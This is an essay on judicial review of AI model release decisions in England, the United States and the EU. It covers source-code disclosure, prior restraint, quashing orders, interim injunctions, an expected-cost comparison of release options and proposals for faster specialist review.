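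Article 78 requires the authorities to protect trade secrets, including source code. They may request only data that is strictly necessary, must keep it secure and must delete it once they no longer need it. A provider ordered to hand over its entire codebase could rely on this article as well as on the general principle of proportionality. For high-risk AI systems, the Act lets national authorities see source code only after other ways of checking the system have failed or proved insufficient. Article 92 has no such condition, though the Commission would be wise to try other methods first.

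A provider that blocks an evaluation could deprive the Commission of the evidence that Article 93 requires, but a court would probably have little sympathy if the provider then complained that the evidence was weak.

In the United States, developers would rely on the constitutional rule that the government must pay for private property it takes. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide manufacturer objected to the EPA's use and disclosure of safety data the company had submitted. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property and that the company could claim compensation for data submitted under a statutory promise of confidentiality, but not for data submitted later, when the law openly allowed disclosure. An American licensing statute could therefore require developers to hand over source code, provided that it specified in advance who might see the code.

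### Is a pre-release licence a prior restraint?

The First Amendment's rule against prior restraints is the American doctrine most likely to limit a licensing law for AI. A prior restraint is an official ban on speech before publication, and courts presume such bans unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case, *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War, even though the government claimed publication would endanger national security.

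A developer could argue as follows:

1. A model's weights, or the answers it produces, are speech.
2. A law that requires official permission before someone may speak is a prior restraint.
3. A law that forbids the release of a model without a certificate requires such permission.
4. The law is therefore unconstitutional unless the government can meet an exceptionally demanding standard.

The best precedent for the first premise is a case about encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program called Snuffle, and the government told him he needed an export licence. A federal judge held in 1996 that source code is speech. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled by two votes to one that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court then withdrew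 that opinion to rehear the case, the government relaxed its rules, and the rehearing never produced a ruling.

Programmers read source code to learn how a program works, but nobody reads billions of weights. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. They rely partly on *Bernstein*, which they read as denying protection to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The Ninth Circuit panel expressed no view on object code, so the case supports them less than they claim. A developer could also argue that nobody can read the numbers in a music file, yet the recording is plainly expression. The comparison is imperfect, because a musician intends listeners to hear a particular song, while a developer does not choose the individual weights or mean anything by them.

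The argument that a model's answers are protected speech has different problems. Users surely express themselves when they write a speech or a novel with a model's help, and Mark and Scher expect courts to protect such text. The answers are less clearly the developer's own speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued the maker of a chatbot after her teenage son's suicide. A federal judge in Florida said she was not prepared, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech, but she allowed the company to raise its users' right to receive information.

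Even if models are speech, the government could dispute the third premise by arguing that it regulates what a model does and not what anyone says. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court held that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it online, because the order targeted the program's function. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court assumed that a law forcing the sale of a social media app affected speech. It applied a moderately strict standard because the law's purpose was unrelated to what people said on the app, and it upheld the law.

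A certificate that depends on whether a model can break into a network fits this reasoning well. One that depends on whether a model explains how to make a virus is closer to censorship, because officials would be judging the content of its answers. The nearest precedent is *United States v. Progressive* (1979), in which a federal judge stopped a magazine from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. Others published similar information while the appeal was pending, and the government dropped the case, so no higher court ruled on it.

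The government could also accept that a licence is a prior restraint and defend it as a permissible one. Mark and Scher, who favour restrictions on dangerous models, think a licensing scheme with proper procedures would survive as an "administrative" prior restraint, even if the First Amendment protects models. The Supreme Court set out the procedures for film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). A censor must approve a film or go to court within a short, fixed period, must prove the film is unprotected, and can hold it back only briefly until a judge decides. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court required only clear standards and access to a court for park permits, because officials did not judge what people wanted to say.

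The statute in the invented case would probably meet the standard in *Thomas* if it defined the danger clearly. It would fail under *Freedman* because the institute has no deadline and the developer has to go to court itself. Congress could avoid much of this risk by giving an American institute 30 days to refuse a certificate and requiring it to justify each refusal before a judge.

No court appears to have decided whether publishing model weights is speech or whether a release licence for AI is a prior restraint. The developer's argument is weaker for a hosted model, which looks more like a commercial service than a publication. It is stronger when a researcher posts weights online with a paper explaining them, as Bernstein wanted to do with his code. But the government also has its best reason to act in advance in that case, because it cannot recall the weights later.

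## Court orders, timing and the cost of error

If a developer proves that a safety body's decision was unfair, irrational or disproportionate, the court normally sets the decision aside and the body decides again, so winning in court does not itself give the developer permission to release its model. This can take months, and developers replace their models quickly. Anthropic, for example, launched Mythos 5.1 less than three months after Mythos 5. A judge's order in the first week of a case may therefore matter more to both sides than the final judgment.

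### Setting the decision aside

In England the usual remedy is a quashing order, which cancels the decision. The High Court can then send the matter back with a direction to reconsider it. *Remedies in Judicial Review* (Kohli and Calzavara, 2026) explains that the court can substitute its own decision only if a court or tribunal made the original one, that body made an error of law, and only one conclusion was open to it. The institute in the invented case is neither a court nor a tribunal, so the judge could not issue the certificate. The judge could order the institute to issue one, but would rarely do so while the institute still had a choice to make.

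A developer can also prove a legal fault and still be refused relief. The High Court must refuse relief if it is "highly likely" that the outcome would not have been substantially different without the fault, unless there is an exceptional public interest in granting it. In *Coulthard v Secretary of State for the Environment, Food and Rural Services*, the claimants went to the Court of Appeal after a judge refused relief on this ground, although the department had acted unlawfully. Suppose the institute wrongly withheld its transcripts, then ran the test again and recorded 70 successes in 100 runs. It would argue that it was bound to refuse release anyway. The developer's best answer would be that, with the transcripts, it could have made a case for a narrower release.

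Under the APA, American courts "set aside" unlawful agency action (vacatur) and usually remand the matter to the agency. They also disregard harmless errors. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority in that case treated as harmless the Pentagon's failure to follow the required procedure before excluding Anthropic.

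Under Article 264 TFEU, the EU courts declare an unlawful act void. They cannot tell the Commission what to put in its place, but Article 266 requires the Commission to take the steps needed to comply with the judgment. Article 101 of the AI Act gives the courts unlimited jurisdiction over fines, so they can change the amount themselves. The equivalent power in competition law carries some risk for the challenger. In 2007, the court now called the General Court recalculated a cartel fine on the chemicals company BASF and raised it from €34.97 million to €35.02 million.

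The practical effect of overturning a decision depends on what the law allows without it. If a court annuls a withdrawal under Article 93 of the AI Act, the provider can sell its model again at once, because a general-purpose model needs no prior approval. Quashing the refusal in the invented case would leave the model off the market, because it would still lack approval.

### Unlawful decisions that stay in force

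Sometimes a judge finds a decision unlawful but thinks that cancelling it immediately would do harm. In *Ahmed v HM Treasury (No 2)* (2010), the UK Supreme Court refused to suspend its order quashing the rules that froze terrorism suspects' assets, because the rules were unlawful and so had no legal effect to preserve. Parliament changed the law in 2022, and section 29A of the *Senior Courts Act 1981* now lets a judge delay a quashing order, attach conditions, treat the decision as valid in the meantime and limit the order's effect on the past. Relevant factors include the nature of the legal defect and the interests of people who relied on the decision.

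Kohli and Calzavara knew of only one use of this power in a civil case as of June 2026. Kent County Council had stopped accepting some of the unaccompanied child asylum seekers it had a duty to look after, and had agreed a protocol with the government that capped the numbers. The High Court quashed the protocol in 2023 but delayed the order for three weeks so that the authorities could make other arrangements, and set a further hearing to check their progress.

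An AI case could meet the same conditions. If the institute had withdrawn a certificate without hearing the developer, but the transcripts showed a real danger, the judge could keep the withdrawal in force for three weeks while the institute held the hearing. If a court quashed a certificate that the institute should never have granted, briefly delaying the effect of the order would give hospitals time to move to another model.

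American judges get a similar result through remand without vacatur. In *Allied-Signal v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1993), the D.C. Circuit found fault with the fees the commission charged companies but left them in place while the commission reconsidered. The court weighed how serious the errors were against how disruptive vacatur would be. Some judges object that the APA does not permit this, since it requires courts to set aside unlawful action. In the EU, Article 264 expressly lets the Court preserve the effects of an act it annuls. In *Kadi* (2008), the Court of Justice annulled an asset freeze because the procedure was unfair, but kept it in force for up to three months so that the suspect could not move his money before the Council corrected the fault.

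An appeal can also leave a successful claimant without a remedy. In February 2026 the High Court held that the British government had unlawfully banned the protest group Palestine Action as a terrorist organisation. Public Law for Everyone's *If proscribing Palestine Action was unlawful* (2026) explains that the court issued its quashing order on 25 February and suspended it the same day pending an appeal. *Analysing the proscription of Palestine Action* (Dobson, 2026) reports that the Court of Appeal ruled for the government in June and set the order aside. The ban therefore stayed in force throughout. The same could happen to a developer that defeated a safety body at first instance.

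### When damages are available

Judges do not award damages in any of the three systems merely because a decision was unlawful. In England the claimant must show that it could have won the money in an ordinary lawsuit, for example by proving that an official knowingly abused a power. It can also claim damages under the Human Rights Act if the decision breached a Convention right. Bank Mellat sued the British government for more than £1 billion after winning in the Supreme Court, and the two sides settled in 2019.

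The United States has waived its immunity from some negligence claims, but not from claims over officials' use of discretion. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), a baby had caught polio from an oral vaccine, and his family alleged that officials had licensed it without first receiving test data that the regulations required. The Supreme Court let the claim proceed because officials had no discretion to skip a mandatory step. By analogy, the victim of a cyberattack might sue a federal institute for certifying a model without running a compulsory test, but not for misjudging the danger after running the test.

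In the EU a claimant seeking damages must prove a sufficiently serious breach of a rule meant to protect it, actual damage and a direct causal link between them. UPS claimed about €1.7 billion after the General Court annulled the Commission's decision to block its takeover of TNT. The court rejected the claim in 2022, largely because UPS had not shown that the Commission's errors caused the loss. A developer would have similar trouble proving that its model would have reached the market and made a profit if the institute had disclosed its scoring code.

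### Relief before judgment

Interim relief is a temporary order a court makes before deciding the case. The English test comes from *American Cyanamid v Ethicon* (1975), and the Court of Appeal summarised it in a July 2025 judgment available on the National Archives website. The judge asks whether there is a serious issue to be tried and whether damages would be an adequate remedy, which they rarely are in public law. The judge then considers the balance of convenience. Chambers' *Public and Administrative Law 2025* (2025) describes this as a comparison of two harms: the harm to the claimant if the court refuses relief and the claim later succeeds, and the harm on the other side if the court grants relief and the claim later fails.

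A claimant who wants an order compelling a public body to act needs a "strong prima facie case", not just a serious issue, according to Local Government Lawyer. The Court of Appeal approved this requirement in *RRR Manufacturing v British Standards Institution* (2024), a claim against a product certifier. Whether it is a fixed threshold was still disputed in 2025, according to No5's *Derby City Council v R (UYR)* (2026), so a developer seeking a temporary certificate should prepare to meet it.

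In the United States, *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008) requires a claimant seeking a preliminary injunction to show that it is likely to succeed, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, that the balance of hardship favours it, and that the injunction would serve the public interest. The APA also lets a court postpone the effective date of an agency's decision. In March 2026, Judge Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California used both powers for Anthropic. Her *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) restored the position before the dispute without requiring the Pentagon to buy Claude. She set the bond, the security a claimant gives in case the injunction proves wrong, at $100.

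Challenging a decision in the EU courts does not suspend it. The applicant must ask for suspension and show an apparently arguable case, urgency and a favourable balance of interests. Urgency is usually the hardest to prove, because EU judges do not normally treat lost income as irreparable unless it threatens the company's survival. In 1999 the president of what is now the General Court refused to suspend a ban on a Pfizer antibiotic, giving public health priority over the company's sales.

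The table applies these tests to the invented refusal and to a certificate that someone else wants to stop. The AI Act has no release certificates for general-purpose models, so the EU row uses the nearest equivalents.

| | Developer challenges a refusal | Someone else challenges an approval |
|---|---|---|
| England | Difficult, because the developer needs an order to issue a temporary certificate | Possible for a serious campaign group that sues at once |
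| United States | Difficult, because postponing a refusal does not create a certificate | Mostly limited to rivals, insurers and victims with standing |
| European Union | A provider could ask to suspend a withdrawal, but lost sales would rarely be enough | A third party would rarely have standing to challenge a decision to accept commitments |

Speed matters for either kind of claimant. On 27 July 2026 xAI challenged a Minnesota law against AI tools that generate fake nude images. The law was due to take effect on 1 August, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026) reports that the federal judge refused interim relief, mainly because the company had waited about three months after the law passed and had not shown irreparable harm. Within weeks of that refusal, an appeals court put the law on hold, according to CBS News' *Federal appeals court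 pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*.

Someone challenging an approval may have only hours to seek a court order. If the developer intends to publish the model's weights as soon as it receives the certificate, a judgment six months later will come too late to prevent this. A judge could forbid publication of the weights for a week, so that both sides can be heard, and still let customers use the hosted version.

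Opponents can also seek an order against the developer itself. In September, Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026). The non-profits Nagle describes want a freeze covering Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI. Neither court appears to have ruled as of December 2026.

A judge who is unsure can refuse interim relief and bring the trial forward. In one English case, the judge did this and set the full hearing for the week of 18 May, about a month later (Open Court Data, 2026). For a developer whose model will be out of date by the autumn, an early trial may be worth more than a small chance of an injunction.

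### The cost of each error

A court that keeps a safe model off the market deprives the developer of revenue and its customers of a useful product. People may suffer attacks if the court allows the release of a dangerous model, and that error is permanent if the developer has published the weights.

In *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986), the American judge Richard Posner gave a formula for deciding whether to grant an interim injunction. A court should grant one if the claimant's chance of winning, multiplied by the harm of refusing it, exceeds the defendant's chance of winning, multiplied by the harm of granting it. Few judges calculate this explicitly, but the formula can show how much the decision depends on whether an order is reversible.

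For an AI model the relevant probability is that the model is dangerous. That differs from the probability that the refusal was unlawful, since an institute can treat a developer unfairly and still be right about its model. Let *p* be the probability of danger, *B* the cost of blocking a safe model until the hearing and *R* the cost of releasing a dangerous one. Keeping the restriction costs less on average if:

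*p* × *R* > (1 − *p*) × *B*, which is the same as *p* > *B* / (*B* + *R*)

Suppose the hearing is three months away. Every figure in the next table is invented, and the last two columns show the expected cost of each order if the model has a 5% or a 15% chance of being dangerous.

| Order until the hearing | Cost if the model is safe | Cost if it is dangerous | Expected cost at 5% | Expected cost at 15% |
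|---|---|---|---|---|
| No release | £60m | £0 | £57m | £51m |
| Hosted release to everyone | £0 | £240m | £12m | £36m |
| Hosted release to vetted customers | £20m | £40m | £21m | £23m |
| Publication of the weights | £0 | £2,940m | £147m | £441m |

If the court can choose only between no release and a hosted release to everyone, it should keep the restriction when the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 20%. If the choice is between no release and publishing the weights, the threshold falls to 2%. A model with a 5% chance of being dangerous should therefore be available on the developer's servers but not as a download. At 15%, the order with the lowest expected loss is a release to vetted customers. A judge who treats the case as a choice between the developer and the institute would miss that option.

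An earlier hearing lowers the cost of blocking a safe model. If the court could hear the case in one month, that cost might be £20 million instead of £60 million, and a 0.7% chance that the model is dangerous would be enough to justify keeping the weights unpublished.

The calculation depends on *R*, which nobody knows to within a factor of ten. If publishing the weights of a dangerous model would cost £294 million instead of £2,940 million, the threshold rises from 2% to 17%. Ten runs on a simulated network do not establish the value of *p* either.

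An average also doesn't show how the losses are distributed. A developer can survive a lost quarter more easily than a small hospital can survive an attack, but a young company with one product might not survive the lost quarter. Both losses depend on which other models people can already use. The table also assigns no value to the evidence about the model that a limited release would produce.

The formula also leaves out legality. An official cannot justify a restriction that Parliament never authorised by showing that it has a lower expected cost. The calculation is for weighing the balance of convenience, when the judge does not yet know who is right, and perhaps for deciding whether to suspend a quashing order. If the developer's case is overwhelming, a judge should require a much greater danger before leaving the refusal in force.

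### Faster and better-informed review

Parliament could replace judicial review of release decisions with an appeal to a specialist tribunal. The UK's Competition Appeal Tribunal hears cases in panels of three that combine lawyers with economists and other specialists. It decides some appeals on the merits, such as those against competition fines, and applies judicial review principles to others, including merger decisions. It can also schedule hearings quickly. After the competition authority blocked Microsoft's purchase of the games company Activision in April 2023, Microsoft appealed in late May and the tribunal fixed the hearing for late July. The companies changed the deal before the hearing.

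An AI tribunal with power over the merits could itself grant a certificate, perhaps limited to vetted customers. This would have several drawbacks for the public. The tribunal would recruit from the same small group of experts as the institute and the developers. A developer could hold back its best evidence from the institute and save it for the appeal. Rich companies can also litigate for many years. The European Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009, and Intel finally defeated that fine in 2024. If only developers could appeal, the tribunal would hear mostly arguments for leniency, so the statute should let some people at risk challenge an approval.

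An independent expert appointed by the court is a cheaper way to inform an ordinary judge. English and American courts can appoint one, and the EU courts can commission an expert report. The expert could read a disputed transcript in a day and say whether the model broke into the network. Bigger questions take longer. In 1996 an American judge appointed a panel of scientists to examine whether silicone breast implants caused disease, and it took about two years to report. A judge who cannot follow the subject may also adopt whatever the expert says, so the judge should ask narrow questions and let both sides challenge the answers.

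Deadlines would help with disputes that are more about law than evidence. The US Supreme Court heard the TikTok case on 10 January 2025 and ruled seven days later, before the law took effect. A statute could also give the institute 14 days to decide again after losing in court. But deadlines can lower the quality of decisions. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that medicines the FDA had approved just before its deadlines were more likely to have safety problems later, although the agency disputed their analysis. If a missed deadline meant automatic release, a developer might submit thousands of pages in the final week.

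A restriction can instead expire unless the authority renews it. The institute might suspend a hosted model for 60 days and need new evidence to extend the suspension, so the developer would get the decision reconsidered without having to sue. But renewal can become routine. In 2018 ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, banned the sale of binary options (all-or-nothing bets on prices) to ordinary investors for three months, then renewed the ban three times before national regulators replaced it. Short restrictions also tend to end before a court can rule on them, which in America may make the case moot.

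Automatic expiry suits hosted models better than open weights. If an overworked institute misses the renewal date for a hosted model, it can impose a new suspension the next morning. If a restriction on releasing weights lapsed, the developer could publish them overnight. The statute should therefore keep that restriction in place until the institute decides to lift it, and set a deadline for that decision.

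The statute could also set its own rule for interim relief. Under the Procurement Act 2023, if a company promptly challenges the award of a public contract in Britain, the authority cannot sign it until a court lifts the automatic suspension. 11KBW's *Stephen Kosmin and Oliver Jackson successfully resist first application to lift* (2026) reports that in May a judge rejected the first applications to lift such a suspension under the new Act. A similar rule could stop any certificate for open weights from taking effect for 14 days, and for longer if someone sued within that time. Rivals would have a reason to file weak claims, so the judge would need power to end the delay within days and to make those claimants pay.
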